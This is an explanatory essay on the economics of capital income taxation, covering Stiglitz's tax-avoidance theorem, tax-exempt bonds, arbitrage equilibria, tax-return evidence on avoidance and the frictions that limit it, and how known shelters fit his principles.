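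The exemption can also change interest rates on other bonds. *Municipal Debt* (Galper, Rueben and colleagues, 2014) analyses it with a simplified model in which total savings are fixed. When exempt bonds draw in savings, other borrowers must pay more to attract money, so the taxable rate rises while the exempt rate falls. People who own only taxable bonds can therefore gain too. Consumers bear part of the cost, because private firms pay more to borrow. Studies that assign the whole benefit to the current owners of exempt bonds miss both effects.

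Gordon and Metcalf (1991), in *Do Tax-Exempt Bonds Really Subsidize Municipal Capital?*, went further and argued that the exemption gives communities little or no subsidy for investment and mainly creates arbitrage opportunities for people in high and low tax brackets. The 8 percent example shows how that could happen. Suppose a town can pay for a school by borrowing or by raising local taxes now. An untaxed resident prefers the town to borrow at 8 percent, because he can keep his money in taxable bonds at 10 percent. A resident taxed at 40 percent gains by buying the town's bonds. For a resident taxed at 20 percent, the school costs the same either way, because her own money earns 8 percent after tax.

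The town saves $2 compared with issuing taxable bonds, but nothing compared with using that last resident's money. So whether the exemption subsidizes schools depends on what the town would otherwise have done. Stiglitz's conclusion that the whole benefit goes to the issuing communities applies when everyone has the same tax rate and the alternative is a taxable bond.

The actual implicit tax is hard to estimate because no taxable bond is identical to an exempt one. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Issues in Tax Reform*, a taxpayer in the 37 percent bracket is indifferent between a 10 percent taxable bond and a 6.3 percent exempt one. In May 2025, a chart in Schwab Asset Management's *Will the "Big Beautiful" Tax Bill Affect Munis?* showed exempt bonds paying more after tax than corporate bonds in every bracket it covered except the lowest, 12 percent. That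 would suggest the marginal buyer has a fairly low tax rate, but Schwab sells investments, and its comparison of two bond indexes also reflects differences in risk.

Other research suggests that investors pay extra for tax-exempt bonds. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Fleckenstein and Longstaff estimated that an investor with a combined federal and state tax rate of 40 percent might accept a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower than taxes alone explain. Part of what looks like an implicit tax may therefore be payment for something else that buyers value. In 2025, Congress considered ending the exemption but kept it, as Taft's *Final Tax Bill Preserves Tax-Exempt Bonds and Expands Affordable Housing* reports.

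### When no price suits everyone

The example with a marginal buyer assumed a limit on how much people could trade. Without that limit, there may be no equilibrium, meaning no set of prices at which the amounts people want to buy and sell are equal.

Suppose again that a taxable bond pays 10 percent and that some people are taxed at 40 percent and others at 20 percent. The first group is indifferent between the taxable bond and a tax-exempt one when the exempt bond yields 6 percent, and the second group when it yields 8 percent. No single yield makes both groups indifferent. At 7 percent, a high-bracket investor can borrow $100 at 10 percent, which costs her $6 after the deduction, and buy an exempt bond that pays $7. A low-bracket investor can sell an exempt bond short and put the proceeds into a taxable bond. He pays $7, which he can't deduct, and keeps $8 after tax. Each makes $1 on every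 $100 without investing their own money, and the Treasury loses $2.

Both taxpayers would like to repeat the trade without limit. At any other yield on the exempt bond, at least one of them would still have a trade to repeat without limit. For example, both want to sell the bond short if it yields 5 percent, and both want to borrow to buy it if it yields 9 percent.

Stephen Schaefer drew attention to this problem in 1982 with an example of two bonds, two payment dates and two tax brackets. *Arbitrage, Clientele Effects, and the Term Structure of Interest Rates* (Katz and Prisman, 1991) explains that he restored equilibrium by assuming that nobody could sell short. Investors then specialize in the bonds that suit their own bracket, and a bond can look overpriced to a group that is unable to profit from it. Katz and Prisman considered a complete ban unrealistic and replaced it with a limit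 on short sales. In their model, arbitrage opportunities remain, but every investor has already reached her limit.

Dammon and Green (1987), in *Tax Arbitrage and the Existence of Equilibrium Prices for Financial Assets*, asked when equilibrium exists without a limit on short sales. Their answer relies on investors' marginal tax rates changing as they trade. The high-bracket investor's interest deductions push her into lower brackets, and the low-bracket investor's extra interest income pushes him into higher ones. If both reach a 30 percent bracket, a taxable yield of 10 percent and an exempt yield of 7 percent are worth the same to them, so they stop trading. Dammon and Green proved that equilibrium prices exist if investors' tax schedules contain some combination of marginal rates that rules out unlimited gains.

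Katz and Prisman point out that untaxed investors weaken this result. A pension fund's tax rate stays at zero however much interest it earns, so trading can't raise it to match anyone else's. With unlimited borrowing, the rates could become equal only if taxable investors deducted enough interest to bring their own marginal rates to zero. Tax revenue would then disappear, as it does by a different route in Stiglitz's model. Since untaxed investors own a large share of bonds, Katz and Prisman expected clienteles and limits on trading to matter in practice.

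Jin and Milne (2006), in *Taxation and Transaction Costs in a General Equilibrium Asset Economy*, take a different approach, building on Jones and Milne's 1992 model. In the bond example the Treasury pays the $2 of profit, and it can't pay an unlimited amount. Jin and Milne therefore include the government's budget and cap the tax rebates that each investor can claim. Real tax systems set such caps far below what the government could pay, for instance with the $3,000 limit on capital losses. Jin and Milne prove that an equilibrium then exists, even with trading costs, many periods and complicated tax schedules. They also note that the older results agree with theirs if the tax schedules are taken to include the rules that would stop very large claims.

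The proof shows that equilibrium prices exist, but not what they are. Basak and Croitoru (1999) addressed that question in *Nonlinear Taxation, Tax Arbitrage and Equilibrium Asset Prices*, using a model with two investors and two risky assets that are taxed differently. They found that prices settle where the two investors together pay the least possible tax, given how they share the risk. Neither investor necessarily minimizes her own tax, because she may choose the more heavily taxed asset if it is cheap enough. The economist Paul Samuelson had remarked in 1964 that rich men would buy bonds from poor men at the government's expense, but few people had worked out the idea formally.

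In their model, investors can also keep different marginal tax rates in equilibrium, as real investors do, because long and short positions are taxed differently. The investors split into strict clienteles when their tax rates are far apart and their wealth is fairly similar. Wealth matters because a high-bracket investor can hold all of the lightly taxed asset only if she is rich enough. However, the model covers only two people and leaves out capital gains taxes.

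Taxing gains only when they are realized makes the problem harder, since an investor may be able to profit over several years even if she can't in any single year. Kühn (2018), in *How local in time is the no-arbitrage property under capital gains taxes?*, considers a share that is certain to rise at the rate of interest. Suppose that rate is 10 percent and the tax rate is 40 percent. An investor who borrows $100 to buy the share and sells it after one year breaks even, because she keeps $106 after tax and owes $106 after deducting the interest. If she sells after two years instead, she gets $121, pays $8.40 in tax and keeps $112.60. Her loan, growing at 6 percent after the deduction, has reached $112.36. She has made 24 cents without risk or money of her own, so the share's price was too low. Kühn rules out short sales of shares, because holding a share long and short at once would otherwise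 give an easy tax arbitrage.

### Investors in different countries

Taxes can also prevent any one set of prices from suiting all investors when countries differ in how heavily they tax one asset relative to another. A difference in overall rates isn't enough, because if one country taxes all investment income at 20 percent and another at 50, investors in both still prefer whichever asset pays more before tax. But suppose country X taxes bonds at 40 percent and shares at 20 percent, while country Y taxes both at 30 percent. Ignoring risk, investors in Y are indifferent if bonds and shares have the same return before tax. Investors in X require bonds to pay a third more than shares, since 0.8 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.33. Gordon and Hines (2002), in *International Taxation*, conclude that no equilibrium would exist without something to limit trading, such as restrictions on short sales.

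Inflation can create such differences between investors in the same country. Suppose bonds in one country pay 15 percent but its currency loses about 10 percent a year, while bonds in another country pay 5 percent and its currency is stable. An untaxed investor earns roughly 5 percent on either. If the tax on interest is 40 percent and the change in the currency's value has no immediate tax consequences, a taxable investor loses about 1 percent on the first bond and earns 3 percent on the second. She can borrow in the weak currency, lend in the strong one and make about $4 a year on each $100. Gordon and Hines note that exchange rate risk keeps this from being costless arbitrage.

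### The wrong owners and the wrong investments

Real taxpayers can't avoid all tax by trading financial claims, as people do in Stiglitz's perfect capital market, so they also change what they own and what they build.

Stiglitz argued that it matters who owns a firm when information is imperfect. In simple models it doesn't, because any owner would have the firm run to maximize its value. The owner receives whatever is left after everyone else has been paid and makes the decisions that no contract covers. Taxes encourage high-bracket people to receive capital gains, which usually come with ownership, and low-bracket people to receive interest, which usually doesn't come with control. He concluded that the tax system "encourages the perpetuation of control of productive assets by the wealthy."

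Suppose the asset in the gold example is instead a small business worth $100. An untaxed owner would run it well enough to raise its value by $11, while an owner with a 50 percent tax rate would raise it by only $10. If the untaxed person owns it, the two people gain $11 in total. If the taxpayer borrows $100 from the untaxed person at 10 percent and buys it, she makes $3, as she did on gold, and the lender earns $10, for a total of $13. Together they are $2 better off, the Treasury is $3 worse off, and the business has produced $1 less. A delayed sale can cause a similar loss if the seller has to keep some control of the land to satisfy the tax rules.

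Evidence from international investment only partly supports this theory. When the United States cut its top personal tax rates in 1986, high-bracket Americans had less reason to favour shares over bonds. Gordon and Hines cite findings that foreign investors, mainly multinational companies, then increased their holdings of American firms, as the theory predicts. But investors everywhere hold far more of their own country's assets than either standard portfolio theory or the tax rules can explain, so taxes clearly aren't the main influence on who owns what across borders.

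The tax system also steers money towards sectors in which people can easily turn ordinary income into capital gains. Stiglitz singled out real estate. Suppose an investor pays 50 percent tax on ordinary income and 20 percent on capital gains, and can put $100 into a factory that earns $10 of ordinary income or into land that will rise in value by $8. After tax, she keeps $5 from the factory and $6.40 from the land, so she chooses the land and the economy loses $2 of income. She would choose the land for any gain above $6.25.

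Exempt bonds can distort public investment in a similar way. A city that borrows at 6 percent may build a road that returns 7 percent, even though the money could have earned 10 percent in private business. The Tax Foundation warns of this overinvestment, especially if a city can pass part of its taxes on to people who live elsewhere. But it also acknowledges the argument that a subsidy can encourage projects that benefit nonresidents, whom the city would otherwise have little reason to consider. If Gordon and Metcalf are right that the exemption hardly subsidizes public investment, both effects are small, and the main result is a transfer from the Treasury to investors.

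## Why do people still pay tax on capital income?

If investors were as rational as those in Stiglitz's model and traded in markets as good, the US Treasury would collect no tax from them. Stiglitz's 1983 paper treats this as an easy test of the theory. The theory fails the test because many people do pay tax on their interest, dividends and capital gains.

In the 1986 paper, Stiglitz considered four explanations. His proofs might be wrong, he might have left out important tax rules, real capital markets might be imperfect, or taxpayers might understand the tax code and the economy less well than he had assumed. He asked his audience to take his word for the proofs. He thought the omitted rules would restrict investors very little in a perfect market, where they could trade around the wash-sale rule and the cap on losses. He concluded that the other two explanations, imperfect markets and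 taxpayers' limited understanding, "probably both play an important role."

Stiglitz had little evidence on how astute investors are about avoiding tax, and he interpreted it in two ways. Daniel Feenberg had found in 1981 that the legal limit on interest deductions constrained almost nobody. In 1983, Stiglitz took this as a sign that investors could easily get around the limit or avoided tax by other methods. In 1986, he cited the same finding as evidence that they weren't using the deductions they were allowed. Choosing between these interpretations requires data on what individual taxpayers do.

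### What tax returns show

The theory can be tested with tax returns. It predicts that a perfect planner would have at least $3,000 of net capital losses every year, enough to cancel the tax on all her gains and deduct the full $3,000 from her wages. Stiglitz wrote that if the $3,000 cap were an important constraint, most people should reach it.

Poterba (1986), in *How Burdensome are Capital Gains Taxes?*, examined a sample of 89,127 federal tax returns for 1982. Among taxpayers who reported any capital gain or loss, 11 percent had reached the cap on deductible losses, while 64 percent had no net loss on either their short-term or their long-term trades. When he weighted taxpayers by their dividends, so that those who owned more shares counted for more, the proportion at the cap rose to 19 percent. Only 2.7 percent of all long-term gains appeared on returns whose losses exceeded their gains.

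About half of the people at the cap in 1982 had been there the year before. Poterba couldn't follow them for longer, so he couldn't tell whether they were skilled planners or had lost a lot of money.

*Capital Gains Taxation and Tax Avoidance* (Auerbach, Burman and Siegel, 1997) follows about 13,000 taxpayers from 1985 to 1994, using IRS records of all their capital sales. More than 2,000 of them had average incomes above $1 million in 1982 dollars. Among taxpayers with gains or losses, the share at the cap on deductible capital losses rose from 5 percent in 1985 to a peak of 16 percent in 1990. Among those with more than $50 million of wealth, it rose from 8 percent in 1985 to between 27 and 34 percent in the early 1990s.

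Bad investments explain some of this, since the peak came around a recession. But people who had ever traded options or sold short were more than twice as likely as others to be at the cap, and their share at the cap stayed near 20 percent in both good and bad years. Auerbach and colleagues took this steadiness as a sign of tax planning.

Reaching the cap saves little tax unless the investor stays there. If she realizes a $100 gain while at the cap, she pays nothing now, but the gain uses up $100 of losses that she could have carried forward. She owes the tax once she runs out of losses. At a 28 percent tax rate and a 7 percent interest rate, a one-year delay reduces the present value of the tax from $28 to $26.17. If she stays at the cap for seven years, the present value falls to $17.44. Nearly half of the people in the sample left after one year and about two thirds within two. As a result,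 the average effective rate on realized gains was never more than 3 percentage points below the legal rate in any tax bracket.

These figures leave out the gains of people who never sell. The comparison in the section on deferral includes those gains, and there taxable income was about 60 percent of economic income for the richest 1 percent. Together, the two findings suggest that wealthy people avoid a good deal of tax by not selling, and much less by offsetting the gains on what they do sell.

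### Trading records and unreported gains

Stiglitz's list of explanations for low revenue left out evasion, which requires no hedge. The IRS estimated that Americans should have reported $43.7 billion of taxable capital gains in 1981 but reported only $25.9 billion. That left 41 percent unreported, compared with 6 percent of wages.

Poterba found signs that false reports had also misled researchers. IRS data showed gains on only about 40 percent of the shares that people sold after holding them for one to six months, which suggested that people were taking losses early and waiting for the lower long-term rate on gains. But in the records of 2,500 customers of a brokerage firm from 1964 to 1970, 57 percent of such sales made money. The difference may arise because the tax data came from other years, when share prices did poorly, or because people reported their losses and left out some of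 their gains.

Later work with tax returns still found little avoidance. Nejat Seyhun and Douglas Skinner concluded in *How Do Taxes Affect Investors’ Stock Market Realizations?* (1994) that relatively few investors trade to reduce their taxes and that such trading has little effect on share prices.

Investors do respond to simple tax incentives. Germany used to exempt most private investors from tax on gains from shares held for more than a year, but ended this exemption for shares bought from 2009 onwards. Buhlmann, Doerrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *How do Taxes Affect the Trading Behavior of Private Investors?*, studied daily records of individual portfolios and found that the probability of selling jumped around the one-year mark. After the reform, the jumps disappeared. Waiting for a date takes much less knowledge and money than keeping a hedge in place for life, so these investors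 may have understood the tax rules well and still been unable to use Stiglitz's methods.

Other habits cost investors money. Studies of brokerage accounts have often found a disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Except with short-term losses and long-term gains, a tax adviser would recommend the opposite.

### When paying the tax is sensible

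An informed investor may still choose to pay tax on a gain. If she has no hedge, she can benefit from selling winners early, because she can then deduct a short-term loss if the price falls back (see the section on Stiglitz's methods). Stiglitz's 1983 paper also shows when she should hold on instead.

Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share that each year either rises by 30 percent or falls by 10 percent, with equal odds, and she will need the money after two years. As in Stiglitz's other examples, long-term gains are taxed at 20 percent, and a short-term loss reduces tax by 50 percent of the loss. After a year the share is worth $130. She can keep it, or she can sell it as soon as the gain becomes long-term, pay $6 of tax and reinvest the remaining $124 in the same share.

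| | Share rises in year two | Share falls in year two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the share | $155.20 | $113.60 | $134.40 |
| Sells, pays tax and buys again | $153.76 | $117.80 | $135.78 |

On average, she does better by selling. Stiglitz proved that such an investor should sell below a critical price and hold above it. In this example, that price is about $475. If the share had jumped to $500 in the first year, selling would have cost her $80 in tax immediately, and she would have done slightly better by waiting.

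Some of the gains in Poterba's data may therefore come from people who were responding sensibly to an imperfect market. The argument works only if long-term gains are taxed more lightly than short-term ones. The two rates were the same in the United States from 1988 to 1990, so a well-informed investor would have realized her losses and deferred all her gains.

### How frictions block each method

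Lawyers and economists use the term "frictions" for the obstacles that keep people from carrying out a profitable tax plan. The law professor David Schizer uses it mainly for constraints outside the tax law, such as trading costs, the risk that the other party won't pay, and the effect on a company's published accounts. Limits within the tax law, such as the cap on deductible losses, can stop a plan just as well.

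Stiglitz suspected that limits on borrowing and short selling were crucial to explaining why people still pay tax on capital income. He doubted that simple trading costs could explain why people avoid so little tax. He thought imperfect information mattered more, because lenders ration credit when they can't tell which borrowers will repay.

The first obstacle to hedged postponement is the short sale, whose proceeds fund the whole hedge in the model. Poterba noted that brokers commonly required private investors to keep a balance equal to half their short position in an account that paid no interest.

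The man with the $10,000 wage in the earlier example sold 1,000 shares short at $100, so his broker would want $50,000, or five years' wages. He also has to add 1,000 shares to each side of the hedge every year. The table assumes that the share price stays near $100, he could have earned 5 percent on the balance, and his tax rate is 50 percent.

| Year | Shares sold short | Balance without interest | Interest given up that year | Tax saved on his wage that year |
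|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | $150,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

In the third year, the interest the investor gives up exceeds the tax he saves. If half of that interest would have gone to tax, this doesn't happen until the fifth year. Stiglitz pointed out that a more careful strategy would need fewer trades, but any version that accumulates hedges until death becomes more expensive over time.

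Year-end rollovers have the same problem. By the fortieth year, the same man would need a short position of about $4 million, and his broker would want a balance of $2 million to support it.

The method that sets short-term losses against long-term gains doesn't need an ever-larger hedge, but the cap on losses, the netting rule and holding-period rules limit it. Stiglitz noted that an investor who sells the same share short within a year of buying it loses the long-term rate. She can short a different share that moves similarly, but then she bears the risk that the two prices drift apart.

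Stiglitz's way around both rules was the riskless options trade, which saved the investor $3,000 in tax on 2,000 packages bought with a $200,000 loan. She loses that saving if buying and selling the three parts of each package costs more than $1.50, or 1.5 percent of the package's $100 price. She also loses it if she borrows at 8 percent while the package earns 5, because the extra interest is $6,000 a year, or $3,000 after tax.

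Borrowing against appreciating assets has different limits. The price of gold can fall below the size of the loan, so a careful bank will lend less than the gold is worth, and the buyer needs some money of her own. The law also limits how much interest she can deduct. Poterba found that in 1982 only 1.7 percent of taxpayers were within $1,000 of that limit, and fewer than one in a thousand were constrained by both it and the cap on losses. If a group of wealthy people were avoiding tax on all their capital income, many of them should have been at both limits.

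Many assets are also hard to hedge. A building's owner, for example, cannot easily sell short another building whose price moves exactly with hers. Shares accounted for only a third of the capital gains Americans reported in 1981, and more than a third came from real estate and other depreciable property. Auerbach and colleagues found that gains on shares, funds and bonds were more likely to escape current tax than gains on real estate and businesses, though the difference was modest.

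Legal risk affects all four methods, since the taxpayer pays now for advice and trades but may lose in court years later. Evelyn Gregory's six-day company followed the letter of the law, but she still lost in court.

### Why companies don't avoid more

Large companies can hire the best advisers and borrow cheaply, so ignorance and credit rationing explain less of their behaviour. Yet the law professor David Weisbach saw an "undersheltering puzzle" among them too, because many didn't use tax shelters much even though shelters seemed easy to use and unlikely to be detected.

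Desai and Dharmapala (2004), in *Corporate Tax Avoidance and High Powered Incentives*, find a possible explanation in the relationship between managers and shareholders. In their model, a manager chooses how much of the company's income to hide from the tax authorities and how much to hide from shareholders and keep for herself. Paying her in shares should make her want to save the company more tax, but it should also make her take less for herself. If hiding income from the tax authorities makes it easier to hide it from shareholders, then taking less gives her less use for tax shelters.

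A study of 658 American companies from 1993 to 2002 examined how share-based pay affects tax sheltering. It estimated sheltering as the gap between the profit each company reported to shareholders and its taxable income, minus the part that accounting adjustments could explain. Sheltering tended to fall when companies increased share-based pay, but the effect was close to zero or slightly positive among companies whose rules gave shareholders more protection.

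This fits the idea that some shareholders don't want their managers to use complicated tax shelters, even when the shelters would save tax. But Desai and Dharmapala acknowledge that their measure is indirect, because a gap between the two kinds of profit can have causes other than shelters. If they are right, shareholders' lack of trust in managers would still limit tax avoidance even if trading became cheaper.

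### Does the Treasury gain anything?

Many people can pay tax on capital income while the government gains little from taxing it. In the gold trade, the Treasury collected $2 on the borrower's gain and gave up $5 on her interest deduction. On its own, the $2 payment would have looked like evidence against Stiglitz's theorem, even though the Treasury was losing money.

In 1988, the economists Roger Gordon and Joel Slemrod tried to measure how much the American tax system raised from capital income on net. They compared the taxes that Americans paid in 1983 with what they would have paid under a tax that leaves capital income out. Under that tax, nobody would report interest, dividends or capital gains, or deduct interest payments, and businesses would deduct the cost of their investments at once. Immediate deduction exempts the ordinary return on an investment, so the difference between the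 two totals measures how much the existing system raised from capital. They concluded that it raised essentially nothing.

In 1983, many people paid tax on their capital income, but others took deductions worth about as much, so total revenue was close to what the theorem predicts. In Stiglitz's model, by contrast, each investor brings her own tax to zero.

Gordon and Slemrod later repeated the exercise with Laura Kalambokidis for 1995 and found that taxing capital income did raise money. Interest rates had fallen since 1983, the year of the gold example. The top tax rate on interest had also fallen, from 50 to 39.6 percent, while the top rate on long-term gains had risen from 20 to 28 percent. These changes made borrowing to save tax less rewarding. If an untaxed fund lends $100 at 6 percent to buy an asset that rises by 6 percent, the Treasury loses 70 cents at the 1995 tax rates, compared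 with $3 in the original trade at 10 percent. The net revenue from capital income therefore depends on inflation, tax rates and how cleverly people trade.

### Funds that sell short to harvest losses

Investment accounts that combine direct indexing with short sales apply part of the theorem on a commercial scale. An investor who owns only shares finds it harder to harvest losses over time, because most of her shares end up worth more than she paid for them. Short positions solve this problem because they lose money when the market rises.

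A manager who receives $1 million from a client can hold $1.3 million of shares for her and sell $300,000 of other shares short. If every share rises by 10 percent, the extra $300,000 of shares gains $30,000 and the short positions lose the same amount. The manager then closes the short positions, reports the loss, and sells similar shares short in their place. This is Stiglitz's hedged postponement with $300,000 on each side.

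The client's tax saving depends on her other income. If she has $30,000 of long-term gains from selling a business, the loss saves her $6,000 at 20 percent. It saves her $11,100 if the gains are short-term and taxed at 37 percent. If she has only a salary, she can deduct $3,000, which saves $1,110, and has to carry the rest forward.

She also pays fees, borrowing costs and a charge for borrowed shares. If these come to 1 percent a year on the $600,000 of extra positions, they cost her $6,000. The client with long-term gains then only breaks even that year, and she still has an extra $30,000 of unrealized gain that will be taxed if she sells before she dies. In practice, individual shares move in different directions, so an active manager can harvest more losses than in this example, but also has to trade more.

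The sums reported for these accounts in 2026 show how much people have invested, not how much tax they save. An independent estimate of the saving would have to subtract these costs and the tax clients pay later, neither of which is subtracted from a manager's advertised figure for harvested losses.

Officials have so far concentrated on other strategies. Both sides of these accounts normally produce capital gains and losses, so the accounts seem to fall between the plain direct indexing that the September 2026 notice accepted and the mixed capital and ordinary positions that it questioned.

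Poterba wrote in 1986 that short sales carried particularly high brokerage costs, but managers now routinely include them in a tax product. Cheaper trading has probably brought wealthy people with large capital gains closer to the theorem, especially if they can delay selling until they die. It has helped people avoid tax on their wages much less, because the cap still limits how much they can deduct. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of the Tax Treatment of Capital Losses* (2011) lists restoring the cap to its 1978 value among the arguments for raising it. The cap has stayed at $3,000 since then while prices have risen several times over, so this friction has grown stronger as trading has become cheaper. If Congress raised it to $15,000, the client with only a salary could save $5,550 a year instead of $1,110, and the strategy would be worth selling to many more people.

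## How many real shelters does the theory explain?

Stiglitz did not count how many real shelters fitted his three principles. Forty years later, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) came close to doing so in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, while building a dataset to test language models. The models produced fully working tax schemes from scratch less than a third of the time. The dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 known American strategies. For each one, it gives the law the strategy relies on, the facts a taxpayer needs, the steps to take, and a legal argument that the steps achieve their goal. Each strategy took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to write up, because public sources never describe a scheme in enough detail for someone to carry it out.

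They sorted the strategies into Stiglitz's categories and added a fourth, "legal cleverness", for schemes that use the wording of the law to avoid tax entirely rather than defer it or use arbitrage.

| Category | Strategies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cleverness | 21 | 58% |
| Deferral | 10 | 28% |
| Arbitrage between taxpayers | 5 | 14% |
| Arbitrage between tax rates, such as turning income into capital gains | 0 | 0% |

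By this count, Stiglitz's principles cover 15 of the 36 shelters. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think he probably didn't consider legal cleverness, which is hard to represent in an economic model.

### A loss on someone else's asset

The first strategy in the dataset begins with a foreigner who owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. He has no use for an $80 loss on an American tax return. He puts the asset into a trust, which takes over his $100 basis. After some further steps, an American holds the sole power to take the property in a sub-trust for himself. US law therefore treats him as the property's owner, so if the sub-trust sells the asset for $20, he reports the $80 loss. The foreigner ends up with property rights worth $20, the same as at the start.

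If the foreigner held the power instead, the scheme would fail, even though the asset would have lost just as much value. The two rules that produce the loss protect the Treasury in ordinary cases. One stops people from wiping out a taxable gain by moving an asset into a trust, and the other stops them from hiding income in trusts they control.

The next table compares this scheme with the ones in earlier sections. It assumes that the taxpayer can deduct $80 at 37 percent in every case and that the interest rate is 5 percent.

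| Scheme | Income that someone reports against the $80 deduction | Cost to the Treasury in present value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a hedge, with the matching gain ten years later | $80 at 37 percent, in ten years | $11.43 |
| Short-term loss with a matching long-term gain | $80 at 20 percent, now | $13.60 |
| Interest paid to an untaxed lender | $80, untaxed | $29.60 |
| Foreigner's loss on an American's return | None | $29.60 |

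The last two schemes cost the Treasury the same amount. The borrower actually paid someone $80, whereas the American in the trust scheme has not lost $80, and nobody else has $80 of extra income.

The category is still debatable. If the foreigner were an American who could deduct the loss at 37 percent himself, passing it to someone else would save no tax. The scheme therefore needs two people in different tax positions, and one could reasonably class it as arbitrage between taxpayers. Sorting schemes by the conditions they need, rather than by their legal argument, would credit Stiglitz's theory with more of them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave each strategy one label and acknowledge that the dataset required debatable legal judgements. They have published only five of the 36 strategies, partly to keep the rest from people who would use them, so few outsiders can check how the count would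 change.

### What the sample leaves out

Of the 36 strategies, 29 come from the IRS's public list of transactions it considers abusive. Four come from court cases, two from drafting flaws in the 2017 tax act and one from an IRS news release. The IRS has no reason to list contributing to a retirement account or holding shares until death, because the law plainly allows both. A sample drawn mostly from that list therefore contains too few of the methods that Stiglitz explains best.

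This may also be why no strategy in the dataset relies on the difference between capital gains and other income. Carried interest relies on it openly, and the box-spread funds had drawn only a notice of concern by September 2026. American companies gain nothing just by converting other income into capital gains, since they pay the same rate on both. Shelter Check includes nine international strategies, eight involving employee benefits, five involving partnerships and four involving corporate tax. Stiglitz made his claim only for the individual income tax, and the count can't show how well it holds there because Blair-Stanek and colleagues don't break down their categories by area of law.

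The answer depends on the list of shelters. Weisbach's *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters* (2001) collects cases to show that courts often accept transactions whose only purpose is to save tax. Most of its main examples fit one of Stiglitz's principles.

| Case or scheme | What the taxpayers did | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| *Cottage Savings* | Swapped mortgages for similar ones to claim losses | Deferral, because they took losses early |
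| *Smith* | Closed the losing side of a commodity hedge | Deferral |
| *Frank Lyon* | Cast an investor with a lender's risks as the owner of a building | Differences between taxpayers |
| *NIPSCO* | Borrowed through a shell company in the Netherlands Antilles to avoid a US tax on interest paid abroad | Differences between taxpayers |
| *Chamberlin* | Passed a company's cash to its shareholders by way of two insurance companies | Conversion of dividends into capital gains |
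| Loss importation | Bought artificial losses that promoters had generated abroad | None of the three |

Weisbach chose these cases to make a point about judges, so they are no more representative than the IRS's list. They do show that conversion has produced real shelters. In *Chamberlin* (1953), shareholders received preferred shares tax-free and sold them two days later to insurers, who expected the company to buy the shares back within seven years. The court accepted capital gains treatment, and Congress had to change the law.

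When they designed Shelter Check, Blair-Stanek and colleagues also left out schemes that depend on uncertainty about what an asset is worth, which raised the share of shelters that Stiglitz's principles explain. Suppose a collector buys a painting for $10,000, finds an appraiser who values it at $50,000, and gives it to a museum. If the IRS accepts the appraisal, a $50,000 deduction saves her $18,500 at 37 percent, so she makes $8,500 by giving the painting away. Stiglitz's principles don't explain her gain, because she hasn't postponed any tax, shifted income to anyone else or changed its type.

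The count also weights a scheme used by three people the same as one that cost billions. The best estimate of the revenue lost to abusive corporate shelters is old. *The Economics of Corporate Tax Selfishness* (Slemrod, 2004) reports that an IRS contractor put the 1999 loss at $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion, about 50 percent more than in 1993. IRS officials warned that the method was better at predicting which returns contained shelters than at estimating how much revenue was lost.

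Deferral probably involves far more money. By Fox and Liscow's figures, the richest 1 percent accrue roughly $1 trillion or more in new gains each year on assets they don't sell. At a 20 percent tax rate, that postpones about $200 billion of tax a year, some of which the owners will pay when they sell. None of this would appear in a list of abusive transactions. Slemrod doubts that anyone could add up the two kinds of avoidance properly. He points out that buying a tax-exempt bond is also avoidance, and that the IRS's audit reports don't separate tax a company had only postponed from tax it would never have paid.

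### Whether the schemes work

A scheme shows a flaw in the law only if the law allows the scheme. Blair-Stanek and colleagues required each strategy to have a "reasonable basis" in the law, the standard that may protect taxpayers from penalties if they disclose their schemes. They note that many strategies that meet this standard would still fail in court, and that taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit.

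The tax lawyer Peter Canellos argued that shelters in general depended on this "audit lottery". He thought courts and experienced lawyers could easily recognize shelters, so disclosure rules and penalties would be enough to stop them. If he is right, many of the 21 cases of legal cleverness come from weak enforcement, and Stiglitz was right to leave them out of a theory about the structure of the tax.

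Weisbach replied that many shelters work under existing law. Reputable law firms gave favourable opinions on them, some were public, and the Treasury or Congress often had to change the rules to stop them. He also doubted that large companies could easily hide a shelter, because it usually reduces their taxable income but not the profit they report to shareholders, and the difference shows up on their tax returns. Shelter Check can't settle this disagreement, because the strategies it covers need a plausible argument, but not necessarily one a court would accept.

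### Basis as a source of artificial losses

An American could claim the foreigner's loss because tax rules often pass an asset's basis from one owner to the next. The basis can then differ from what the new owner has lost.

An owner can also use a company to deduct the same loss twice. Suppose a woman bought land for $100 that is now worth $20. She transfers it to a new company in return for all its shares. The law traditionally treated this as a mere change of form, so she paid no tax, and her shares and the company's land each had a basis of $100. If the company sold the land and she sold her shares, each reported an $80 loss, and together they deducted $160 for an $80 fall in value. The same rule counts gains twice, which raises more tax, but owners can choose to put only their losing assets into companies. Congress restricted the double deduction in 2004.

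Basis can also move from one asset to another. Suppose a subsidiary pays $100 for 100 of its parent's shares, and the parent then takes back 95 of them in return for a note. If the law treats the note as a dividend instead of payment for the shares, the subsidiary hasn't used up any of its basis. It can claim the whole $100 as the basis of the five shares it kept, sell them for $5 and report a $95 loss. The food company Heinz tried a version of this, and the U.S. Court of Federal Claims denied the deduction in *H.J. Heinz Company and Subsidiaries v. The United States* (2007).

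A third method, used in versions of the Son of Boss shelter, is to record a cost and ignore a debt that goes with it. An investor would sell borrowed Treasury bonds for $1 million and put both the cash and her duty to return the bonds into a partnership. The two cancelled out, so her stake was worth almost nothing. But she counted only the cash in its basis and claimed a loss of about $1 million when she sold the stake. An article described on TaxProf Blog cites a government estimate that the shelter had cost more than $6 billion since the mid-1990s. Stiglitz's principles don't cover Son of Boss, although the article traces it to "short-against-the-box", the hedge that his investor used to postpone her gain.

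It is reasonable to treat basis as a fourth structural flaw, because the double loss on the land would still save tax if everyone had the same tax rate, all income were of one type and the interest rate were zero. But some of these schemes depend on the same rule as deferral. If the law taxed gains and losses every year, the foreigner's asset would already have a basis of $20 when it reached the trust. Annual taxation wouldn't help against Son of Boss, however, because the investor's cost was wrong from the first day.

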